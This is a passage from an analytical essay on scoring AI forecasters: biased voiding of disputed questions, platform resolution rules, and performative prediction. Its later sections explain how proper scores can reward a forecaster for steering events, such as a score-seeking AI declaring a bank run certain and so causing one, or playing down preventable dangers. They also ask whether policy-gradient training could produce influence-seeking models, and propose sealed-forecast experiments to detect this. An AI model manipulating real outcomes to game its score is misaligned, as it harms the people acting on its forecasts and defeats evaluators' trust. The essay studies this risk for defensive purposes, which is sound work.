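A customer who knew the error rate e that the forecaster had allowed for could recover the event's chance from the report r, as (r − e) / (1 − 2e), but in practice the customer won't know e. The organiser can instead ask separately for the chance that the event will happen as the rules define it and the chance that the resolver will get it wrong. If an independent panel then checks the outcomes before the organiser scores the event forecasts, guessing the original resolver's mistakes no longer improves those forecasts' scores.

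### How voiding can flatter overconfidence

Dropping a disputed question is neutral between forecasters only if the decision to drop it has nothing to do with the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 95% chance and only 900 happen. The hit rate is 90%, so the forecaster is overconfident. If the organiser then voids half of the 100 misses and none of the hits, the hit rate rises to 94.7% (900 of 950), and the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated.

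Voiding questions can also reverse a ranking. On the full set, a second forecaster who correctly said 90% every time would have had a better Brier score than the overconfident forecaster, 0.0900 against 0.0925. On the 950 remaining questions, the overconfident forecaster has the better score, 0.0499 against 0.0521.

Questions are probably more likely to be voided after a miss than after a hit. A forecaster who said 95% and was wrong is more likely to search the rules for a flaw than one who was right. The event that makes a confident forecast wrong can also invalidate the question. For example, if a company is taken over a week before it was due to publish its results, both the forecast and the question's assumptions fail.

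Forecasters can learn to exploit the pattern. If the organiser keeps a fraction a of the yes outcomes and a fraction b of the no outcomes, the report with the best expected score is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

When p is 90%, a is 1 and b is one half, this again gives 94.7%. If b is zero, the best report is 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus warns question writers about this case, where a question has no clear way to resolve as no and so can realistically end only in a yes or an annulment. One example is "Will it emerge that someone tampered with the river gauge at Harle?", with no date after which a lack of evidence counts as a no.

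Like resolvers, the people who decide whether to void a question shouldn't see the forecasts, so that their decisions stay neutral. Where possible, they should also judge the wording before they learn the outcome, by asking whether the rules give a clear answer for each way the event could have gone. The organiser can then check for bias by publishing the voided questions with everyone's forecasts and the answer each question would most likely have resolved to. If the answer forecasters favoured would have been wrong much more often on those questions than on similar ones that counted, voiding has made confident forecasters look more accurate than they were.

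### Comparing the remedies

We can compare the remedies on the same data by returning to the flood-wall example from the discussion of AI resolvers. On five of its 100 questions, the resolver misread the rules the same way Alder did and wrongly resolved them as yes. Alder had forecast 90% on those five, and Birch had forecast 20%.

| Treatment of the five questions | Birch's Brier score | Alder's Brier score | Better score |
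|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wrong outcomes | 0.127 | 0.115 | Alder |
| Give them half weight, fixed in advance | 0.114 | 0.117 | Birch |
| Void them | 0.100 | 0.120 | Birch |
| Have a panel correct them | 0.097 | 0.155 | Birch |
| Score them both ways | 0.097–0.127 | 0.115–0.155 | Undecided |

Voiding ranks Alder and Birch correctly here but hides most of the difference between them. Birch had read the rules carefully and Alder hadn't, and this showed only on the voided questions.

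A panel may find a defensible answer even to a vague question. But if forecasters could reasonably have read the question in two ways, voiding it is fairer than penalising those who guessed the wrong reading. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat by the end of 2021. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as regular selling, or as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to define the terms more precisely and settle the bet. The bettors could not have known in 2016 which definitions the arbiter would choose.

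A panel can also make a track record less accurate even when all its rulings are correct. Suppose 20 of 500 outcomes are wrong, and ten of the errors hurt Alder by half a Brier point each while the other ten help it by the same amount, so its average is correct. If Alder's company appeals against only the ten that hurt it and wins every time, Alder's average becomes 0.01 better than it should be. The panel therefore needs to review questions that the organiser selects by rule, such as those with the largest disagreements plus a random sample, as well as those that somebody has complained about.

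Scoring under each possible outcome suits disputes that are still open, as when Good Judgment published two sets of Senate scores while Alaska was undecided. To compare two forecasters, the organiser first gives every disputed question the outcome that favours one of them, then the outcome that favours the other. If the same forecaster leads both times, the disputes don't affect the ranking. With many disputed questions, the gap between the two results gets very wide, because the method assumes that all of them could favour the same forecaster.

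A panel that can't settle a question might instead put a probability on the answer. If it thinks a yes is 80% likely to be right, the organiser can score each forecast f as (f − 0.8)². This is 0.16 lower than the average of the two possible scores, weighted 80 to 20, whatever the forecast, so the differences between forecasters' scores are the same under either method. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion on the prediction market Manifold, a user suggests a similar compromise for markets.

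The probability has to come from evidence about the event. A benchmark shouldn't copy Polymarket's 50-cent payout for "unknown" by recording an outcome of 0.5. If it did, forecasts of 97% and 3% would both score 0.22, and a forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% would get a perfect score.

Giving risky questions less weight is the weakest remedy, but it needs no decision after the event. The organiser must fix the weights before anyone forecasts. Metaculus makes the same point about days within a question: their weights must be equal, or at least decided in advance, for the score to stay proper. Halving the weight of misses afterwards, like voiding half of them, would turn a 90% hit rate into 94.7%.

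The result in the table assumes that the organiser marked down exactly the right five questions. This is optimistic, since most disputes fell outside the markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro's model rated riskiest. However, marking questions down loses little precision. If an organiser halves the weight of 100 questions out of 500, the average score is about as precise as one from 476 equally weighted questions.

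These remedies work best together. A panel can correct an outcome when the rules and the evidence give a clear answer, and void the question when the rules don't. While a decision is pending, the organiser can publish the range. Lower weights can reduce the harm from undetected errors.

### What platforms' own rules say

Metaculus has two labels for questions that it can't resolve. "Ambiguous" means that the facts are unclear, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. "Annulled", introduced in April 2023, means that the facts are clear but the question is flawed or one of its assumptions failed. Metaculus doesn't score questions with either label. If a source becomes defunct or inadequate, Metaculus staff try to find an equivalent before giving up on the question, unless the rules specify otherwise.

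Metaculus also demands stronger evidence for complaints made after a question has closed if nobody raised the problem while it was open. This is a sensible defence against complaints motivated by a bad score, but it also applies to forecasters who find flaws that only become visible when something unexpected happens.

Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group whose decision is final, for questions it considers among the top 1% in potential impact. This reduces the number of voided questions but gives forecasters more reason to predict the council's opinion.

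When Metaculus discovers a mistake, it can resolve the question again. Under its competition rules, last modified in June 2025, such corrections generally don't change prizes or official placements already announced. This is reasonable for prize money, which is hard to take back, but it means a bot's official rank may depend on an outcome that Metaculus has since reversed. Anyone who cites the rank as evidence of skill should recalculate it from the corrected outcomes.

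ForecastBench has no such cut-off for its dataset questions, because it always uses the latest data. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, according to Karger and colleagues and slides from ForecastBench (2025). During a Polymarket dispute, it therefore scores forecasters against traders' guesses about UMA's vote. The final score depends on the platform's decision, even if that decision is wrong. In describing resolution, Karger and colleagues don't say what happens if the platform voids the market.

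Betting companies have a different problem because they hold customers' money and must pay it to someone. According to Underdog Sports' *Prediction Picks Esports*, if organisers cancel a final before it ends, holders of "yes" contracts receive the last traded price before the cancellation, and holders of "no" contracts receive the rest of the dollar. This is fair to traders, who get roughly what they could have sold for. But a forecasting tournament that adopted the rule would reward forecasters for agreeing with the market. Voiding the question would be better, provided the cancellation had nothing to do with who was likely to win.

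Published scores can also change without any correction. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus found that their forecasts and results relative to the market had not changed. The index adds back the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, and that average had risen by 37%. Rankings can also change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below it by April as more outcomes came in.

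Someone who sees only a forecaster's latest score can't tell whether it changed because the organiser corrected a mistake, changed the formula or added new questions. The organiser can make this clear by keeping dated copies of the scores and a public list of every outcome it has changed or voided, with the reason and the effect on each forecaster's average.

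## Why accuracy scores reward a forecaster for moving events

Correcting the record doesn't help when the forecast itself changed the event. Suppose newspapers publish an AI system's warning that a bank will probably suffer a run, and frightened depositors then withdraw their money. The resolver correctly records that the run happened, and the forecaster gets a good score. A forecaster that cares about its score might have a reason to publish such warnings.

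### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, he reasoned that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert K. Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In the definition quoted by *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), such a prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts.

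Grunberg and Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether a forecaster could allow for people's reactions to the forecast and still be right. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

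A graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the event's true chance after publication on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%, shows why. The true chances for all possible forecasts form a curve from the left edge to the right edge. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the true chance equals the forecast. The curve can't start below the diagonal or finish above it, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

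With the simplest curve, a straight line, the true chance is a + bp, where p is the forecast and b is the influence slope, the amount the true chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a version in which the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event would have a 60% chance without a published forecast, and its chance moves a fifth of the way towards any published number. Its true chance is then 0.48 + 0.2p, and the fixed point, a / (1 − b), is still 60%.

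The argument fails if the curve has a break. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so every forecast is wrong. Jumps like this are plausible wherever people act on a threshold, as when school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a set level. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

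A forecaster that doesn't know the curve can sometimes find a fixed point by correcting its mistakes. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, and the forecaster starts by forecasting 100% for many similar events. It sees 80% of them happen, so it forecasts 80% next time, and 70% happen. Its next forecasts are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, and they settle at 60%. Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the study of "performative prediction" in machine learning in 2020, proved a general version of this. If a developer keeps retraining a model on data its own predictions have influenced, the model settles if the influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

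### Why the best score is somewhere else

A forecast at a fixed point is honest in the sense that the forecaster believes it will be correct once published. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that a forecaster that wants the best expected score generally wouldn't choose such a forecast.

With the Brier score, the reason is visible in the formula that proves the score is proper. If the forecast is p and the true chance after publication is q, the expected score is

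(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls from 0.25 when q is 50% to zero when q is 0% or 100%. In the original proof, the forecaster couldn't affect the second term. Here q depends on p, so the forecaster may improve its score by giving up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

Replacing q with a + bp gives an expected score of

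a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p².

When b is below one half, this is lowest at p = (2a − b) / (2 − 4b). If the formula gives a number outside the range from 0% to 100%, the lowest point is at 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to that number. The table applies the formula to three events.

| True chance after forecast p | Honest forecast | Expected Brier score | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after it | Expected Brier score |
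|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 + 0.2p | 60% | 0.2400 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.2393 |
| 0.30 + 0.5p | 60% | 0.2400 | 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |
| 0.72 + 0.2p | 90% | 0.0900 | 100% | 92% | 0.0800 |

In the first row, the forecaster exaggerates slightly for a tiny improvement in its score. In the second, it claims to be certain of an event it knows has an 80% chance. The third row has the same influence slope as the first, but the event was already likely, so the forecaster gains more by exaggerating.

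A forecaster can get a good score by predicting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing it into a state that is easier to predict, which they call steering. In the second row, raising the forecast from 60% to 100% would worsen the expected score by 0.16 if the event's chance stayed at 60%. But raising the forecast also raises that chance to 80%, which improves the expected score by 0.20, so the gain from steering exceeds the loss in accuracy by 0.04.

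A small exaggeration nearly always raises the expected score because the penalty for it depends on the square of the error. In the first row, raising the forecast from 60% to 61% puts it 0.8 points above the true chance, which lowers the expected score by 0.00006. It also makes the event slightly more predictable, which adds 0.0004. The exceptions are a fixed point at exactly 50%, where a small push either way barely changes predictability, and a curve that is flat at the fixed point, where a small change in the forecast doesn't influence the event. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any smooth, strictly proper score, if the response curve is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0% and 100%.

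They also calculated how large the error can get. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true chance by at most b/2, where b is the influence slope. If b is below 1, the report is also within b / (2 − 2b) of the fixed point. With a slope of 0.2, the report can therefore be up to 10 percentage points from the true chance and up to 12.5 points from the fixed point. Under the logarithmic score, the maximum error is less than half as large, about 0.22b, because that score penalises unjustified certainty so heavily. In the second row of the table, the best report under the logarithmic score would be about 82%, leading to a true chance of 71%.

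The problem is small when influence is small. The possible error shrinks in proportion to b, and the improvement in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to b², except near 0% and 100%. If the event in the first row drifted only 2% of the way towards the forecast, the best report would be 60.2%, and it would improve the expected score by 0.000004, an incentive too small for any forecaster to notice on one question.

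Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. Across 948 random examples, the highest-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, roughly the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These examples probably overstate the danger in practice, because few published forecasts are likely to move events as much as the simulated ones did. The paper's figures imply that the strongest response in each example, the equivalent of b, averaged about 0.56.

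Special scoring rules can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as the organiser likes, though they are impractical.

### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

Even a forecaster that always reports a fixed point can do great harm if there are several to choose from. Suppose that if newspapers publish a 5% chance of a bank run, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If they publish 95%, depositors panic and the true chance is 95%. Both forecasts are honest, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.0475. Their expected logarithmic scores are also equal, so neither scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the forecast that makes a bank run unlikely.

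In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, the true chance after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The middle one scores worst because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. The paper proves that with any strictly proper score, the best-scoring fixed point on a yes-or-no question is always either the highest or the lowest available.

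A forecaster can score better still with a forecast that isn't a fixed point. By the same formula, a forecast of 0% leads to an 8.1% chance of a run and an expected score of 0.081, while a forecast of 100% leads to a 94.6% chance and an expected score of 0.054, the best available. A forecaster that cared only about its Brier score would therefore forecast a run with certainty and very probably cause one.

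Correcting past mistakes doesn't reliably lead to the harmless fixed point either, because a small difference in the first forecast can decide whether most of these banks suffer runs. A forecaster that starts at 55% would find runs slightly less common than it predicted and keep lowering its forecast towards 10%. One that starts at 65% would find them slightly more common than it predicted and keep raising its forecast towards 90%.

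### Why calibration can't reveal influence

A calibration chart doesn't show how often the events would have happened after a different forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 banks a 95% chance of a run, and 950 have one. The chart would look perfect whether all the banks were already in serious trouble or the forecasts caused most of the runs, so that only 50 banks would have had one after a forecast of 5%.

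Perdomo makes the same point about much stricter tests, which require a forecaster to be calibrated within every subgroup of cases that an auditor checks, such as large banks or banks in one country, as well as overall. Perdomo proves that a forecaster allowed to choose at random between slightly different forecasts can efficiently learn to pass a wide range of these tests, however its predictions influence events. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

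A forecaster can pass these tests and still score badly. In Perdomo's example with a jump at 50%, a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can get in that example. If it always forecast 0%, the true chance would be 1% and its score would be 0.01. It would do equally well by always forecasting 100%, which would make the event almost certain.

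Poor calibration doesn't identify influence either. The forecaster in the first row of the table says 63.3% when the true probability is 60.7%. That gap would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 1,300 such forecasts, and even then it would look like ordinary overconfidence.

In the second row, the forecaster says 100% and the event happens 80% of the time. A customer who treated that gap as overconfidence might correct every 100% to 80%. But if the customer published 80% and people responded to that instead, the event would happen only 70% of the time. Only outcomes that follow a different forecast, or no forecast, can show how much the published number mattered.

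### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act to prevent a predicted event, the influence slope is negative, and a warning can score badly because it worked. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and the measures always work. If the forecast is 50% or lower, they do nothing and many people are infected. Every forecast is therefore wrong, a problem sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

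The Brier score, where lower is better, makes this worse. If the forecaster gives a 90% chance of an outbreak, policymakers prevent it and the forecast scores 0.81. If the forecaster says exactly 50%, the highest number that policymakers ignore, the outbreak happens and the forecast scores 0.25. No other forecast scores better, so the forecaster gets its best score from a forecast just too low to make policymakers act. Boeken and colleagues show that a pair of forecasts, one for each policy, could both be correct.

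The same problem arises in a milder form when the response varies gradually with the forecast. Suppose the operator of Harle's reservoir releases more water the higher the forecast, so that the chance of a flood is 0.95 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is 63.3%, with an expected score of 0.232. A forecaster can improve this to 0.230 by saying 60%, because the lower forecast raises the true chance of a flood to 65%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

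A forecast of 100% protects Harle best in the short run, because it cuts the chance of a flood to 45%. Its expected Brier score is 0.55, much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. Exaggerating is still not a good policy, because the operator would soon learn to discount the warnings. But anyone comparing flood forecasters by their scores could dismiss the one whose warnings had prevented the most damage.

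Elections can produce a similar effect without anyone trying to prevent the outcome. In another of Chan's models, a very confident forecast pushes the true chance back towards 50%, for instance because a candidate's supporters think the race is won and stay at home. If a candidate would have a 90% chance with no published forecast, publishing 90% reduces that chance to 64%. The honest public forecast is about 78%, but a forecaster who privately said 90% before anyone published a forecast would have understood the race just as well.

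### Whether training produces forecasters that seek influence

A forecaster seeks influence if it works out how each forecast would change events and then picks one for that effect. A forecaster can also move events without seeking influence. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its forecaster, each in a different city where people act on the published numbers, and keeps the version with the best Brier score. If bold forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, the boldest version may score best, even though neither it nor the company intended to affect events.

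These two systems might publish the same numbers for a while, but they would behave differently when conditions changed. The merely bold system would keep exaggerating even where nobody was listening, which would lower its scores. The system that sought influence would exaggerate only where doing so improved its score, and it would play down dangers that people would prevent if warned. It might also look for new ways to affect events.

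Developers increasingly use accuracy scores to train forecasters as well as to judge them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes several systems that learn from accuracy rewards such as the Brier score. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), for example, the reward is one minus the Brier score, and filters remove information from after each question's cut-off date so that the model can't look up the answer.

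The best reason to doubt that such training teaches a model to seek influence is that the outcomes are usually fixed before training begins. A model trained on last year's elections can't change who won. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on historical data may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to use forecasts to change outcomes, because that would give it no advantage in training. If people later act on the model's forecasts and the model understands this, it may adjust its forecast and its belief until they agree, which can happen only at a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, as in the bank run, the one it reaches would depend on where it started.

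Training on live questions removes part of this protection. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models about 500 new questions a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. It scores the forecasts the next day, when the outcomes are known, and uses the scores to update the models. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Forecasts can't change the weather, and this design doesn't reward influence over other outcomes if nobody acts on the training forecasts. But a company could use the same method to train on forecasts it had published to thousands of customers, who might act on them.

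What the model would learn depends on the training method. Suppose the model currently forecasts 60% for the event whose true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast. One method treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast a little towards it. Since the event happens 60% of the time, the upward and downward moves cancel out on average, and the model stays at the honest forecast. Researchers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

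Another method, policy gradient, tries different forecasts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. After a forecast of 58% the expected Brier score is 0.242, and after 62% it is 0.238, so training favours 62%. The same comparison then favours still higher forecasts, up to 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the two methods lead to different forecasts even though both use the same proper score. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses policy gradients.

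Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, would weaken this effect, though not by design. It compares several attempts at the same question. Han and colleagues describe a project that used it to train a large model on about 10,000 resolved questions. If a company published only one of the attempts and scored them all against the same outcome, any influence the published forecast had on that outcome would also change the other attempts' scores, so the published attempt would get little extra credit for it. This would no longer hold if the company published a single forecast per question and compared scores across questions.

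Developers can also bring the incentive back through choices outside the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system does not act on it, and warns that changes to training can reveal it. Treutlein and Hudson describe a developer who tries many training set-ups and keeps the one with the best accumulated score. Even if no set-up rewards influence, this search would favour any forecaster that had learned to raise its score by influencing events. Customers who choose forecasters by track record create a similar selection effect, whatever the developers do.

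When influence is weak, though, the reward may be too small to affect training or selection. For the first event in the table, each forecast would need more than 200,000 trials before the advantage of saying 63.3% instead of 60% reached two standard errors. For the second event, about 400 trials of each would show that 100% scores better than 60%. Training can respond to weaker signals than this by combining many questions, but the comparison suggests that the danger is greatest where a few forecasts have large effects.

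Nobody appears to have shown an AI forecaster learning to move real events, and most of the training methods described here give it little incentive to do so. These methods don't guarantee honesty, though, because a model can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded and pursue it on new questions, as Treutlein and Hudson point out. A developer can still avoid rewarding influence directly by keeping training forecasts away from anyone who might act on them.

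## Finding out whether a published forecast changes outcomes

How much a forecaster can gain by steering events depends on its influence slope, which is how strongly events respond to its published numbers. Published forecasts and their outcomes aren't enough to estimate the slope, so the most reliable method is to publish a random subset of forecasts, withhold the rest and compare the outcomes.

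### Publishing some forecasts and sealing others

A sealed forecast is one that an organiser records and time-stamps but keeps from everyone who could act on it until the outcome is known. In the simplest experiment, an AI system forecasts a large number of events. The organiser publishes a random half of the forecasts, seals the rest, and later compares how often the events happened in each half. Since chance alone decided which forecasts were published, any large difference probably comes from publication.

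Publishing a forecast of 80% won't do much if everyone already believed 80%. Effects can also cancel out if some forecasts make events more likely and others make them less likely. The organiser should therefore record what people would have believed anyway, such as that morning's market price, and separate the forecasts above it from those below it. Suppose a set of AI forecasts is 20 percentage points above the market price. The events happen 50% of the time when the forecasts are sealed and 55% of the time when they are public. Publication raised the public number by 20 points and the events' chance by 5, so the influence slope is 5/20, or 0.25.

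If the gaps between forecast and market vary, the organiser can plot outcomes against gaps and fit one line for the sealed forecasts and another for the public ones. The sealed line will slope upwards if the AI's forecasts contain information that the market's don't. The public line will be steeper if publication pushes outcomes towards the forecasts. The influence slope is the public line's slope minus the sealed line's.

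These experiments need many questions. If the event rates in the two groups are p and q, the number of questions needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Event rate when sealed | Event rate when published | Influence slope, if the public number moved by 20 points | Questions needed in each group |
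|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.05 | 39,200 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.10 | 9,800 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 385 |

Metaculus's MiniBench has about 60 questions every two weeks. At that rate, an experiment with 1,560 questions in each group would take two years, and the operator would probably replace the model before the experiment finished.

A small experiment that finds no effect is only weak evidence that there is none. With 385 questions in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so an organiser who found no difference still couldn't rule out a slope of 0.35.

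The experiment needs fewer questions when events are predictable. Suppose half the events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and the organiser compares each outcome with its own forecast instead of counting how many events happen. Outcomes vary less around these forecasts than around the overall average, so about 560 questions in each group are enough to detect a 5-point effect. Readers can also learn about one Senate race from a published forecast for another, so the organiser has to publish or seal all the forecasts on a topic together. This grouping nearly doubles the number of questions needed if each topic has ten questions and outcomes on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1.

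The organiser should lock all the forecasts before randomly choosing which to publish and which to seal, so that the forecaster can't write them differently depending on whether they will be published. Competitors can also weaken the comparison, because if another company publishes a similar forecast, sealing this one hardly changes what readers see. The experiment then measures only what this forecaster adds, and understates the influence of AI forecasts as a group.

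Forecasts that people need for their safety, such as flood warnings, should not be withheld for an experiment. An organiser can withhold forecasts only on questions where doing so causes no harm, or have two good models forecast each event and publish one of the two forecasts at random. The second design always gives readers an honest forecast, but good models seldom disagree by much, which makes an effect hard to detect. If the two forecasts were 10 points apart and each extra point in the published forecast raised the event's probability by 0.2 points, the event rates would differ by only 2 points between the groups, and the experiment would need 9,800 questions in each group.

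### When everything has to be published

An organiser that intends to publish every forecast can still randomise the timing. Suppose it has forecasts for 400 state legislative races and releases 100 each week in random order. After the first week, it can compare donations in the 100 races with a public forecast and the 300 without one. The random order matters because editors would probably start with the most exciting races, which would have attracted money anyway. Donors may still distort the comparison by waiting for a forecast they know is coming. The method works well for outcomes that can be measured repeatedly, such as donations or prices, but less well for election results, because every race has a public forecast by polling day.

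A forecast's audience sometimes varies by accident, as when a website goes down in one region or a local paper drops its forecast column for a week. Comparing places that saw a forecast with places that didn't is fair only if the reason for the difference is unrelated to the event. Usually the reason is related. For example, more people look up a bank's chance of collapse when the bank is already in trouble.

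*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites a natural experiment in some French overseas territories, which voted after exit polls had come out until a reform changed the timing. Researchers found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when the exit polls came first. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast does, so a forecast would probably have a smaller effect.

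The weakest design compares events before and after publication. Suppose an AI system reads a bank's poor results and raises its chance of a run from 5% to 20%, and withdrawals double the next day. Depositors may have reacted to the forecast or to the results themselves. A short time window helps a little, because less other news can arrive in ten minutes than in a day. The comparison is much more convincing when a forecast changes for a reason unrelated to the event, such as a software bug.

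### Performative power

The influence slope describes the effect on one event. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a broader measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour, which they designed with digital platforms and competition policy in mind. An investigator chooses a group of n people, a list of actions the company could take and a way to measure changes in behaviour. Performative power is the largest average change that any of those actions could cause:

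P = max over actions f of (1/n) Σ E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company took action f.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a company that can influence traffic by changing its published traffic predictions. Suppose that predicting a jam on a bridge sends a fifth of drivers on a detour that takes ten minutes longer. The average change is two minutes per driver. Some other prediction might shift traffic more, so the company's performative power is at least two minutes. Any well-run experiment with a single action gives such a lower limit, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the company's algorithm works or what it is trying to achieve.

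Performative power and the influence slope can differ a great deal. If a forecast keeps 5% of each candidate's supporters at home, its performative power over voters is substantial because it changes many people's behaviour, but its influence slope is close to zero because it hardly affects who wins. The reverse is true of the forecast for Harle's reservoir. Thousands of residents ignore it and one operator acts on it, so the average change per person is tiny even though the chance of a flood changes a lot. An investigator who studied only the residents would miss the influence.

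Hardt and colleagues also proved that a company with little performative power can gain little from steering people. In their model, a monopoly has the most power, and competition between just two companies can reduce that power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. This is mildly reassuring for AI forecasting, which has many suppliers. But if the suppliers use similar models and publish similar numbers, readers will see something close to a single forecast.

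### Voters

Elections have the best experimental evidence, although most of it concerns turnout or opinions and not who wins.

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested whether people move towards the majority view. They asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies, gave them a figure for each policy's public support, chosen at random between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Raising the stated public support from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by about 8 points, or 1.4 points for every 10.

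The effect was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections. Only the first was statistically significant, and people with strong opinions changed their views least. The researchers measured opinions immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. They also told people the probability that a policy would pass and found no effect, though the published paper omits that comparison.

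Westwood and colleagues found that probabilities can mislead people about how close an election is. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. A projected vote share of 55% was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%.

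The researchers then ran a game with 1,171 players. Each player started with $15 and joined a team. Players were told that voting, which cost $1, would make their team more likely to win. Winners gained $2 each and losers lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random. When the probability was 20 percentage points away from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 points, and at 40 points away it fell by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it only ranged from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to find.

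Westwood and colleagues think effects this large could have mattered in 2016, when forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance and she lost three states by less than a percentage point each. That depends on whether one side reacts more than the other. Suppose two candidates have equally many supporters and 60% of each side would normally vote. If a forecast reduces turnout by 3.4 points among the favourite's supporters only, the favourite gets 48.5% of the vote and loses. If it reduces turnout equally on both sides, the race stays tied. In the game, players voted less whether their team was far ahead or far behind. The researchers base their argument for a lopsided effect mainly on other evidence, such as the left-leaning audiences of the websites that published forecasts.

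Field experiments with real voters have mostly found smaller effects. After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in a tie, Enos and Fowler (*Pivotality and Turnout*, 2014) told a random group of voters about the tie before the election was held again. This had little effect on turnout, and any effect was concentrated among frequent voters. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (*One in a Million*, 2020) showed voters polls that suggested either a close race or a one-sided one. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between beliefs about closeness and turnout. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much their messages changed people's beliefs, and Westwood and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether a voter has read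 a postcard.

Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report evidence that closeness does matter in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They argue that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so the wording may have obscured the effect of believing that an election is close.

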